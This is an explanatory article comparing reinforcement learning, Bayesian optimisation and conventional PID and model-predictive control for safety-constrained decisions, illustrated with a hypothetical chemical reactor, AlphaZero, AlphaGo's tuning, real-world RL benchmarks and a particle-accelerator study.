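# Applying reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation to safety-constrained real-world decisions

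## How reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation learn from trials

Reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation are families of methods that improve decisions by trial and error. They start without a complete description of the system they act on, and use the measured result of each trial to choose the next. Reinforcement learning handles sequences of decisions in which each decision changes the situation for the next, as when a robot walks or a doctor adjusts a dose week by week. Bayesian optimisation tunes a handful of settings that someone fixes before a trial and scores afterwards, such as the composition of an alloy or the learning rate of a neural network.

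The mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, came out of operations research in the 1950s. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces Bayesian optimisation to work by Kushner in the 1960s and Močkus in the 1970s. The method became widely known after Jones and colleagues published an algorithm in 1998 for engineering problems where each evaluation takes a lot of time or money.

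The difference can be seen in a hypothetical chemical reactor that runs one batch a day. Coolant carries heat away, and the plant can adjust the coolant valve every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Running hotter may raise the yield, but the temperature must not exceed 100 °C. Reinforcement learning would choose all 288 valve positions, whereas Bayesian optimisation would choose only the temperature set point for each batch and leave an ordinary controller to adjust the valve to keep the temperature near it. A year of operation gives 105,120 valve decisions but only 365 finished batches.

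### The Markov decision process

At each step of a Markov decision process, the system is in a *state* $s$ and the decision-maker, or agent, takes an *action* $a$. The system then moves to a new state $s'$ with *transition* probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a number, the *reward* $r$. In the reactor, the state might include the temperature, the coolant flow and the time since the batch began. The action is the valve position for the next five minutes, and the transition is the change in state that chemistry, physics and disturbances produce in that time. The reward is zero until the batch ends, when it equals the yield as a percentage of the theoretical maximum.

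The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. This assumption can easily fail for the reactor if the state is only a temperature reading. Two batches at 85 °C will heat up differently if one holds more unreacted material, but their thermometer readings are the same. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats such cases as partially observable. The simplest remedy it describes is to include the last few observations in the state.

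A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that maps the state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Comparing policies requires a score for a whole sequence of rewards. That score is the *return* from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, interpret $1/(1-\gamma)$ as an effective horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count substantially. A factor of 0.95 gives 20 steps, or 100 minutes of a 24-hour batch. The yield arrives only at the end, so at the first valve decision it would carry less than a millionth of its full weight. Because the batch has a fixed length, engineers can set $\gamma = 1$, which makes the return equal to the final yield. The best policy for a fixed-length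 task generally depends on how much time remains, so the reactor's state should include the elapsed time.

The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The related function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. $Q_\pi$ is more useful for making decisions because its values can be used to rank the actions directly.

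### How a policy improves

Value-based methods estimate $Q$ and read the policy off it. They exploit a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which the best possible policy must satisfy:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. In words, the value of an action is its reward now plus the value of the best action available afterwards. Q-learning, the classic value-based algorithm, moves its estimate a small step $\eta$ towards the right-hand side after every transition:

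$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose the current estimate for some valve position is a final yield of 60, the best estimate in the next state is 70, there is no reward yet, and $\eta = 0.1$. With $\gamma = 1$, the new estimate is 61. The policy then chooses the valve position with the highest estimate. The simplest form of this method learns slowly. It uses each transition once, in order, so each batch carries information about the final yield back by only one decision, and that information would take 288 batches to reach the first valve setting of the day. Practical versions learn much faster because they store old transitions and replay them many times.

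Policy-gradient methods skip the detour through values. They write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, often the weights of a neural network, and climb the slope of the expected return $J(\theta)$. They can estimate that slope from trials alone:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

(With discounting, later terms also carry a factor $\gamma^t$.) The update makes the actions of high-return batches more probable. It can handle valve positions on a continuous scale because it never has to search for the highest $Q$. But the estimate is very noisy, because a good yield counts in favour of all 288 valve settings of that day, including the bad ones. Subtracting a learned estimate of the normal return from $G_t$ reduces the noise. This gives an *actor-critic* method, in which the policy is the actor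 and the value estimate is the critic.

Model-based methods first learn the transition probabilities and rewards, then compute a policy from the learned model. For the reactor, the model might predict the temperature five minutes ahead from the present temperature and valve position. Every five-minute interval then supplies a data point, whatever the yield, and planning takes only computing time. Murphy presents this as a way to reduce the large number of real interactions that the other two approaches may need. However, a policy that performs very well in an inaccurate model can fail on the real reactor.

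All of these methods need exploration, because data cover only the actions that someone has taken. If the first batches run with the valve 40 per cent open and give a tolerable yield, a policy that always takes the best-looking action may never try 30 per cent. The learned model has the same gap, since no data constrain its predictions for untried valve positions.

The crudest remedy, $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, takes the action with the highest estimated reward most of the time and a random one with probability $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the reactor would receive about 29 random valve positions in every batch. Boltzmann exploration chooses actions with higher estimated rewards more often, so it explores most when the estimates are close. In Murphy's example, two actions have estimated rewards of 4.9 and 5.1. An $\epsilon$-greedy rule with $\epsilon = 0.1$ takes the better one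 95 per cent of the time, while a Boltzmann rule takes it 55 per cent of the time. When the estimates are 1 and 9, the Boltzmann rule almost always takes the better one.

More careful rules also track how uncertain each estimate is. An *optimistic* rule takes the action whose reward could plausibly be highest. *Thompson sampling* chooses each action with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one, given current evidence. Researchers usually judge exploration by *regret*, the expected reward lost compared with the best policy. Gazi and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the true regret in a real deployment, because that requires knowing the best policy's value. Regret also doesn't measure temperature unless the designer has included temperature in the reward, and all of these rules treat a random valve position that overheats the batch as an ordinary observation.

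### Bayesian optimisation as a loop

Bayesian optimisation looks for the input $x$ that maximises an unknown function $f(x)$ when each evaluation is expensive. According to Frazier, most successful applications have at most about 20 inputs, and the budget is typically no more than a few hundred evaluations. The method needs neither a formula for $f$ nor its derivatives. After a few initial trials spread over the permitted range, it repeats a short loop:

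1. Fit a Gaussian process to all past trials.
2. Find the input that maximises an acquisition function, a score for how useful the next trial would be.
3. Run the trial at that input.
4. Add the result to the data and return to the first step.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. It begins with a prior mean $m(x)$, the guess before any data, and a *kernel* $k(x,x')$, which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. For past inputs $X$ with noisy results $y$, the updated mean and variance take the following form, as in *Beyond Objective-Based Improvement* (2026):

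$$\mu(x) = m(x) + k(x,X)\left[k(X,X) + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I\right]^{-1}\left(y - m(X)\right)$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\left[k(X,X) + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I\right]^{-1} k(X,x)$$

The first formula corrects the prior guess using the differences between the observed outcomes and the prior guesses for them, $y - m(X)$, and gives most weight to trials near $x$. The second starts from the prior variance and subtracts the reduction in uncertainty due to the trials. Because it does not contain $y$, the model's uncertainty for a given kernel and noise level depends on where the trials took place and not on their results, so a surprising result narrows the uncertainty band as much as an expected one would.

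The term $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise, the scatter between repeated trials at the same setting. *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) makes the usual assumption of independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and the same variance everywhere. A common kernel is the squared exponential,

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

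where $s$ is the prior standard deviation of the function and $\ell$ the *length scale*, the distance over which results remain informative about each other. The squared exponential assumes a very smooth function. The Matérn family, the main alternative, allows rougher ones.

In the reactor example, the engineer assumes a prior mean yield of 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, a length scale of 5 °C and batch-to-batch noise of 1 point. One batch at a set point of 80 °C yielded 70 per cent, and another at 90 °C yielded 74 per cent. The formulas then predict a yield of 72.4 per cent at 95 °C, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. With an assumed length scale of 20 °C, the same two batches would give a standard deviation of 1.4 points at 95 °C. Much of the apparent certainty in a Gaussian process comes from assumptions such as the length scale.

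Software usually fits the length scale and noise to the data, which works poorly at the start, when there are few trials. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend adding a prior that keeps the fitted values in a sensible range. Repeating one setting several times before optimisation begins gives a first estimate of the noise, though in the reactor each repeat takes a day.

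The acquisition function turns mean and uncertainty into a choice. *Expected improvement* is the average amount by which a trial at $x$ would beat the best result so far, $f^*$, counting a worse result as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(f(x) - f^*, 0)\right] = \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \Delta = \mu(x) - f^*$$

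Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. The *upper confidence bound* is simpler, $\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$, with $\beta$ setting the weight on uncertainty. *Enhancing Gaussian Process Surrogates for Optimization and Posterior Approximation via Random Exploration* (2024) explains the compromise in it: the maximum probably lies where the mean is high, but the mean may be inaccurate where the variance is high, and a trial there improves the model. If the plant allows set points of 80, 85, 90 and 95 °C, the scores for the next batch, with $f^* = 74$ and $\beta = 2$, are these:

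| Set point | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 70.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 72.0 |
| 85 °C | 72.1 | 3.1 | 0.49 | 78.2 |
| 90 °C | 73.8 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 75.8 |
| 95 °C | 72.4 | 4.0 | 0.91 | 80.4 |

Both scores are highest at 95 °C, even though the predicted yield is lower there than at 90 °C, because the prediction at 95 °C is more uncertain. This setting is the closest to the temperature limit, which neither formula includes.

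Expected improvement in this form assumes trials without noise. In a noisy system, the best result so far may be partly due to luck, which makes it an unreliable baseline $f^*$. Stenger and colleagues prefer other acquisition functions for very noisy problems, but say the standard form remains popular in control and robotics and may work well enough. They recommend choosing the tested setting with the best predicted mean when the budget runs out, rather than the one with the best single result.

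### Tuning a controller as policy search

Reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation are more alike than their notation suggests. Murphy describes Bayesian optimisation as a sequential decision problem in which each trial changes what the agent knows about the function but not the function itself. In principle, the agent could solve this problem exactly and plan all the remaining trials together. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation instead chooses each trial as if it were the last because, as Frazier notes, looking further ahead is extremely hard to compute. Frazier also notes that expected improvement is optimal, under its own assumptions, only when one trial remains.

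Stenger and colleagues class controller tuning by Bayesian optimisation as a special case of reinforcement learning. In this kind of tuning, an engineer fixes the form of a controller and leaves a few numbers $\theta$ open, such as its gains or set point. Each trial, or episode, runs the system from start to finish with one choice of $\theta$ and records the measurements and control signals. A formula chosen in advance turns that record into a single score, $J(\theta)$. Stenger and colleagues count this as reinforcement learning because the controller is a policy with parameters $\theta$, and finding the best $\theta$ is what reinforcement-learning researchers call episodic policy search. The controller already handles the dynamics moment by moment, so the optimiser only has to deal with a static function from a few numbers to a score.

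Their own example is a cart that must balance a pole upright while moving to new positions. The controller comes from control theory and has four gains. The example fixes three and tunes the fourth between −10 and −2, with a 30-second episode for each trial. After three random trials the optimiser chooses the rest, and by its tenth step the Gaussian process predicts the optimum accurately despite considerable noise. The optimiser never uses the equations of motion, and it does not need the Markov assumption because it never predicts one state from another.

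In the reactor, the controller still makes its 288 valve adjustments a day, but the optimiser receives only one yield per batch and does not use the temperature record. A single set point also rules out some policies that reinforcement learning could find, such as running hot in the morning and cooler towards the end. The engineer can allow some of these policies by adding a second set point for the afternoon, but the optimiser then has a larger space to search with the same one trial a day. The controller also holds the temperature only near the set point, so a batch set to 95 °C may still peak above 100 °C. The peak temperature is a second unknown function of the set point, and the optimiser has to learn it from the same few batches.

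## Why success in board games may not carry over

The reactor gives one result a day, and any overheating happens in a real vessel. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in board games, where results come quickly and mistakes do no physical damage. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go given only the rules. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, it won 155 and lost six.

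### What the games supplied

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero trained. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide 800 simulations of how the game might continue, and favours the moves that the simulations visited most. It plays both sides to the end and scores the game −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then shifts the network's estimate towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured. The next games use the adjusted network.

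Nearly every step of this loop relies on something that a chemical plant lacks. The program is given the exact rules, so it can compute the position after any sequence of moves without error. It does not need to estimate transition probabilities from data, as a learner in the reactor would. The rules also specify which moves are legal, and AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, so it cannot break a rule even when it plays at random.

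The simulator was also fast. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games, and chess training took nine hours. Each game started from the opening position, however badly the last one had gone. The rules decided the winner without measurement error, and no quantity besides the score, such as a temperature, mattered. Losing did no harm, and a terrible move used only a fraction of a second of computing time. AlphaZero began with random play, and throughout training it added noise to its move probabilities so that it kept trying unfamiliar moves.

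The preprint gives 44 million training games for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go. The Go figure is uncertain because the journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reports 13 days of Go training, up from 34 hours. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, pointed out that the number of Go games had also risen, to 140 million. A plant that runs one batch a day would need more than 57,000 years to run even 21 million batches.

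### Bayesian optimisation in AlphaGo

AlphaGo's developers also used Bayesian optimisation, and its trials were as harmless as the self-play games. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that they routinely used it to tune settings for AlphaGo's play, such as how widely the search explored and how much weight it gave to each of two ways of judging a position. Each tuning task involved three to ten settings. No formula connects these settings to the chance of winning, but the team could estimate that chance by playing a new version against a fixed baseline and counting the wins.

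They first varied one setting at a time over a grid of values, with 1,000 games for each value. One value took about 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, and six settings with five values each would have taken 8.3 days. With Bayesian optimisation they used only 50 games per trial, which at the same rate is about 20 minutes. Fewer games mean a noisier result, but the size of the noise follows from the number of games $N$ and the observed win rate $\bar p$:

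$$\hat\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{N}}$$

At a win rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for 50 games and 1.6 points for 1,000. The team supplied the standard error to the Gaussian process with every result. The reactor's engineer has no formula for the error and can estimate it only by repeating batches.

Tuning AlphaGo's search settings before the match with Lee Sedol raised its win rate from 50 per cent to 63.2 per cent in one round of design and 64.4 per cent in another. A tuned formula for dividing thinking time between moves won 66.5 per cent of games against a version that spent a fixed 30 seconds on each. The best values were often far from those the developers had found by hand. Many settings also interacted, so nobody could have found the best combination by adjusting them one at a time. Chen and colleagues call the tuning a significant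 factor in AlphaGo's strength against Lee Sedol, although these win rates come from games against other versions of AlphaGo.

The best settings were very different for the fast versions of AlphaGo, which searched for about a quarter of a second per move to generate training data, and they changed again when DeepMind moved the program to new chips. The team reran the optimisation, and the only consequence of a bad setting was losing some games to the baseline version. If a new raw material shifts the reactor's best set point, however, another 100 trials take 100 days, and the reactor may overheat during any of them.

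### Nine challenges outside the game

In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) list nine difficulties in applying reinforcement learning in practice. They contrast simulators, where data are effectively unlimited and bad actions have no consequences, with real systems, which are noisy, slow or expensive to run and rarely come with a good simulator. The nine challenges fall roughly into three groups.

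| Group | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Safety limits | Limits that the system should never, or only rarely, exceed; rewards that are poorly specified or combine several aims; operators who want to understand the policy |
| Uncertain or noisy dynamics | Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards; systems that are only partly observable or change over time; the need to compute actions in real time |
| Expensive trials | Few samples from the live system; training from fixed logs; large numbers of state variables and actions |

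Safety limits make exploration difficult. A learner without prior knowledge of the danger lowers its estimate of a dangerous action only after trying that action or a similar one. In chess, the rules exclude forbidden moves in advance, but nobody can list the forbidden positions of the coolant valve, because a position that is harmless at 80 °C may provide too little cooling at 95 °C. Even after trying a dangerous action, the learner may not learn to avoid it. If the reward is the yield and hot batches yield more, the update makes the valve positions that overheated the batch more probable. The usual learning curve plots the return, so this failure appears as an improvement. Detecting it requires counting the violations separately, and Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester propose a separate count for each limit.

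An automatic shutdown can hide the problem further, because a policy that ignores the limit may come to depend on the shutdown and run the plant right at the shutdown threshold every day. Operators would want to know whether an odd pattern of valve movements is a clever discovery or a fault, which is hard to determine from a neural network.

Uncertain dynamics can undermine the update, which relies on the Markov assumption. Suppose coolant takes ten minutes to have any effect. The temperature change over the next five minutes then results from an earlier valve position, but the update attributes it to the latest one. A policy trained this way may keep opening the valve because the temperature has not yet responded, and then cool the batch too far. Slow computation has much the same effect, since the reactor's state changes before the action arrives. If a sensor is stuck at 85 °C, a steady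 batch and a runaway batch look identical, so the learner averages their values. Equipment also wears. As deposits build up on the cooling surfaces, the stored transitions no longer match the plant's behaviour, and an unchanged policy that worked for months performs worse.

Reinforcement learning estimates values and policy gradients by averaging over trials, and when trials are expensive, there are often too few for a reliable average. After ten batches, one lucky delivery of raw material can dominate the estimate, and halving the random error takes four times as many batches. As a result, the policy performs poorly for a long time before it settles, and repeated training runs give very different results. Old logs add data, but they cover only what the operators tried, and each additional sensor or valve enlarges the space that the data must cover.

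### How far performance fell in experiments

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of eight of the challenges, leaving out explainability. The four simulated tasks were swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid walk. The cart has one control and the humanoid has 21. Two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, learned each task. D4PG is an actor-critic method, while DMPO alternates between giving more weight to the better actions in its data and training the policy to reproduce them. Each algorithm trained for 30,000 episodes, with five repetitions from different random starting points.

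The experimenters introduced the difficulties one at a time before combining them. To test delay, they held back actions, observations or rewards for a set number of steps. Performance fell as delays grew, but much less with late rewards than with late actions or observations. On most tasks, performance dropped markedly only when rewards arrived about 100 steps late or more. The learner can eventually connect a late reward with the action that earned it, but a late action can arrive too late to help control the body.

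Researchers simulated poor instruments by adding random noise to actions and observations, and by making sensors freeze at their last value or drop out. Frozen and missing readings both reduced final performance significantly. Adding meaningless variables to the state did less harm. It slowed learning a little, but the algorithms still reached their best performance on three of the four tasks.

To imitate a changing system, the team altered physical properties such as pole length, ground friction or joint damping. A D4PG policy that had already finished training often failed completely under these changes. When the team varied the properties from episode to episode during training, learning slowed as the range widened.

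In the safety experiment, the learners ignored limits on quantities such as the cart's position and acceleration. The violations were not spread evenly over an episode and became more frequent while the cart swung back and forth. The experimenters then mixed the limits into the reward:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{limits}}$$

Here $r_{\text{limits}}$ counts the limits respected at that step. Raising $\alpha$ soon reduced violations, but setting it too high ruined performance on the task. The formula does not specify which $\alpha$ keeps violations below a required number.

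To test learning from logs, the team recorded policies that performed at roughly 75 per cent of full strength. D4PG learned none of the tasks from these logs. Critic Regularized Regression, an algorithm designed for logs, did reasonably well on the walker and quadruped tasks but failed on the other two.

The combined test put delays, noise, faulty sensors, extra variables and changing physics into the same task. In the easy version, actions and observations each arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and sensors failed with a probability of 1 per cent, for one step at a time. The hard version had delays of nine steps for actions and observations and 40 for rewards, noise of 1.0, and sensor failures with a probability of 10 per cent that lasted ten steps. The average scores were as follows, with D4PG first and DMPO second:

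| Task | No difficulties | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 / 859 | 482 / 464 | 175 / 156 | 108 / 138 |
| Walker | 983 / 978 | 514 / 474 | 75 / 65 | 60 / 63 |
| Quadruped | 999 / 998 | 788 / 568 | 268 / 180 | 281 / 145 |
| Humanoid | 934 / 788 | 103 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Each of the easy difficulties alone had left performance close to the best possible. Together they lowered D4PG's score by 21 per cent on the quadruped and 89 per cent on the humanoid, partly because delays add up. If an observation is three steps old and the action takes effect three steps later, the correction comes six steps after the disturbance, which would be half an hour with the reactor's five-minute steps.

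A system's stability seems to matter more than its size. The quadruped has more sensor readings than the humanoid and more controls than the walker, yet its performance fell the least in the easy test. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe the quadruped as the most stable of the four bodies and the humanoid as the least stable. A reactor in which heat speeds up a reaction that releases more heat is more like the humanoid.

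These scores come from 2020 algorithms with settings tuned for the undisturbed tasks. The experimenters call the learners naive because nothing in their design addresses the difficulties. A newer algorithm, or one that records its recent actions to allow for delay, might do much better. The combined test also had no safety limits, so its falling scores measure lost performance, not how often a policy would have caused harm.

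### The trial budget of a reactor

At one batch a day, the 30,000 episodes that each of these learners used would take 82 years. Ten million interactions would take about 95 years at 105,120 valve decisions a year, and would span some 34,700 batches. If exploration overheated only one batch in a hundred, about 347 batches would overheat before training ended.

Ten million is an illustrative figure, and algorithms differ widely in the data they need. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that the method DMPO builds on uses an order of magnitude fewer samples than PPO, another common algorithm. A tenfold saving would shorten the reactor's training to nine and a half years and leave about 35 overheated batches. Without that saving, training on 95 identical reactors in parallel would take one year but would not reduce the number of overheated batches. DeepMind could solve its problem with parallel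 machines because it only had to reduce training time.

Bayesian optimisation of the set point fits this budget better, since a search of 200 batches ends within seven months.

### Racing and the two conditions for success

Learned policies have also succeeded outside board games, including on physical hardware. Gazi and colleagues describe one that defeated champion human racers in Gran Turismo, a highly realistic car-racing simulator. They also cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), whose learned policy won at drone racing with real aircraft. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list successes on real robots, such as opening doors and grasping unfamiliar objects.

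Gazi and colleagues attribute such successes to two common features. The learner could interact extensively with the target environment or a faithful simulator of it, and the environment's main variables and dynamics changed little afterwards. Gran Turismo had both features. Its developers trained the policy against a varied population of opponents entirely in simulation, where crashes damaged nothing, and then raced it without further learning. The physics, available actions and aim stayed the same from race to race, although the opponents changed.

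Gran Turismo and AlphaZero fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because both systems competed in the same simulator they trained in. Drone racing is better evidence, since the policy had to win in physical flight. Even so, a race has a known course and a clear winner, and a crash in a closed area usually destroys nothing more than a drone. The explanation is also based only on successes. Without a count of projects that had both features and failed, it gives no estimate of how likely success is when the features are present.

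The 2020 experiments provide part of that missing comparison. Their learners had 30,000 episodes in the same environment they were scored in, and in the easy combined test the physics varied only within a fixed range. Both conditions, plentiful interaction and steady dynamics, roughly held, but the scores still fell sharply. These conditions therefore do not seem to be enough when observations are late and unreliable, at least for algorithms that make no allowance for this. Longer training might have closed some of the gap.

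The conditions are not strictly necessary either, since Gazi and colleagues report promising health trials in which data were limited and people's circumstances changed. They are better used as a guide to how hard a problem will be. The reactor is hard by this measure because it has too few batches for extensive interaction, and its dynamics change with wear and new deliveries of raw material.

Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer trials but still relies on the system changing little. A standard Gaussian process treats batches from January and November as measurements of the same function. If deposits weaken the cooling over the year, a January batch that stayed below 100 °C at a set point of 95 °C will still count as evidence that 95 °C is safe in November.

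## Choosing between reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimisation and conventional control

The reactor already has an ordinary controller on its coolant valve, and the engineer may not need a learning method at all. In conventional control, engineers design a controller from a formula or a model of the process instead of learning it by trial and error. The most common formula is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. If $e_t$ is the measured temperature minus the set point, the valve opening is

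$$u_t = u_0 + K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{j \le t} e_j + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

With $K_P$ at 4 percentage points per degree, a reading 2.5 °C too high immediately opens the valve by another 10 percentage points. The sum corrects errors that persist, and the last term responds to a rapid rise. The engineer has to choose three gains and a set point.

Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the formula with a model $f$ of the process. Every five minutes it would plan the next hour of valve positions by solving

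$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{11}} \sum_{k=0}^{11} \ell(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k), \quad T_{k+1} \le 100 - m$$

Here $\ell$ penalises distance from the set point and large valve movements, $T$ is the predicted temperature, and $m$ is a margin in degrees for errors in the model. The controller applies only the first valve position, takes a new measurement and plans again. Unlike a PID controller, it can start cooling before the temperature rises.

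### Five questions about the problem

Each approach needs something different from the engineer. According to Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics requires little prior knowledge but a great deal of data. Bayesian optimisation of a controller requires only a few runs on the hardware, but someone has to supply the controller's structure. Five questions establish what is available:

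| Question | Favours Bayesian optimisation | Favours reinforcement learning | Favours conventional control alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many trials are affordable? | Tens to a few hundred | Up to millions of interactions, usually simulated | Only enough to fit or check a model |
| How many numbers must be set? | Usually fewer than ten | Thousands or more | Few enough to calculate or set by hand |
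| Do actions have delayed effects? | Yes, but a controller handles them within each trial | Yes, and nobody knows a good rule for them | Yes, and a model predicts them well |
| Does a good controller structure exist? | Yes, with a few uncertain settings | No | Yes, and standard settings are good enough |
| Is there a simulator, or are there logs? | Useful but not essential | A fast, faithful simulator or varied logs | Enough data to build a model |

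Choosing the controller structure first makes sense because it affects the other decisions. A PID loop for the reactor has four numbers to tune, while a neural network that sets the valve directly may have thousands. If the existing controller already meets the requirements, the engineer can leave it as it is.

Bayesian optimisation needs more trials as the number of settings grows. Stenger and colleagues suggest starting with $d+4$ trials for $d$ settings, unless safety calls for a more cautious start. One set point would therefore take five batches before the optimiser chose anything, and a separate set point for each hour of the day would take 28. Those 24 settings would also exceed the usual limit of about 20.

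Bayesian optimisation can handle delays within a trial because it scores only the finished batch, but effects that carry over from one trial to the next cause problems. For example, if a hot batch leaves a residue that slows the next one, the yield no longer depends on the set point alone. A sequential method can include the residue in its state if the plant can measure or estimate it.

A simulator lets a reinforcement learning agent make its mistakes in software. It can also supply the model for MPC or a first guess for the Gaussian process. Logs can partly replace a simulator, but only for temperatures close to those at which the plant has already run.

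When the answers conflict, the choice of method should usually depend on how many trials can be run. More engineering may produce a simulator or a better controller structure, but it can't shorten a day-long batch.

For the reactor, most of the answers support combining a PID loop with Bayesian optimisation. A PID loop can probably hold the temperature near a set point, and the engineer can tune its gains from the many temperature readings in each batch. The loop also handles the coolant's ten-minute delay, which falls within a batch. Nobody can calculate how the set point affects the yield, but the engineer can search for a good one over 200 batches. The engineer should therefore keep the PID loop on the valve and choose the set point by safe Bayesian optimisation, with the constraint that every batch stays below 100 °C.

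If the PID loop reacts too late and the temperature overshoots, model predictive control is the next thing to try. Reinforcement learning is worth considering only if the plant has a simulator that reproduces runaway heating, and if varying the temperature through the day is expected to give a much higher yield than two or three set points.

### Bayesian optimisation in 110 hardware studies

Published practice fits this advice about small numbers of settings. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers, all published by the end of 2025, in which every trial ran a controller on physical hardware. They searched for "Bayesian optimization" in titles and abstracts from ten leading control venues, ten leading robotics venues and two major control conferences. They then added papers from elsewhere, but they do not claim to have found every relevant paper.

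The vast majority of the studies tuned fewer than ten parameters. Fifty-seven used the basic method with no extensions. Sixteen used safe exploration, which tries to keep every trial within the limits, and ten handled unknown constraints in the looser form, where only the final answer must comply. Only two allowed for a system that changes over time, as the reactor does when deposits build up. A study can use several extensions, so these counts overlap.

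The survey lists 28 studies of locomotion, such as the gait of a walking robot, and 26 of laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and small drones. Stenger and colleagues say that researchers use the demonstrators mainly to show that a new method works in principle. Another 11 studies cover industrial and process control, with applications including a milling machine, a waste crane and several particle accelerators, but none involves a chemical reactor.

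A survey of published successes cannot give a success rate. Teams that damaged a machine or found nothing better than the old settings had less reason to publish, and nobody knows how many there were. Most of the problems in the survey were small, which may be because the method fails on larger ones or because engineers seldom try them. The 57 studies that used the basic method do not show that safety extensions are unnecessary. A pendulum that falls over does little damage, so its owners can accept trials that a reactor's operators could not. The survey covered only Bayesian optimisation, so it cannot show whether another method would have done better on the same machines.

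### A direct comparison on a particle accelerator

*Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning* (Kaiser, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on ARES, an electron accelerator in Hamburg where operators regularly have to steer and focus the beam onto a screen. The five settings to adjust are the strengths of three focusing magnets and the angles of two steering magnets. An operator specifies a target for the beam's horizontal and vertical position and size, and the error is the beam's average absolute difference from these four targets.

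The reinforcement-learning policy was a small neural network that took the measured beam, the current magnet settings and the target as inputs and returned a change to each magnet. It trained for 6 million steps in a fast simulator that varied the incoming beam, the target and the magnets' misalignment between episodes. The team then used it on the accelerator without further training. Bayesian optimisation started each run with no data, tried five random settings, and chose the rest by expected improvement. The team tested both methods on the same 300 tasks in simulation and ran them back to back on 22 of those tasks on the accelerator.

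| | Learned policy, simulated | Bayesian optimisation, simulated | Learned policy, real | Bayesian optimisation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps allowed per run | 150 | 150 | 50 | 75 |
| Median final error | 4 µm | 45 µm | 24 µm | 44 µm |
| Runs that came within 40 µm | 92% | 43% | 55% | 45% |
| Median steps to get there | 7 | 40 | 12 | 45 |

The learned policy beat Bayesian optimisation in 96 per cent of simulated tasks but in only 13 of 22 on the real machine. If each method were equally likely to win each task, the policy would still win at least 13 of 22 about a quarter of the time. The drop is partly due to the screen, which measures the beam only to within about 20 µm, close to the policy's median error. Kaiser and colleagues also mention imperfections in the simulator as a general cause of such gaps. The evidence that the policy tunes faster is stronger than the evidence that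 it produces a better final beam in any particular run.

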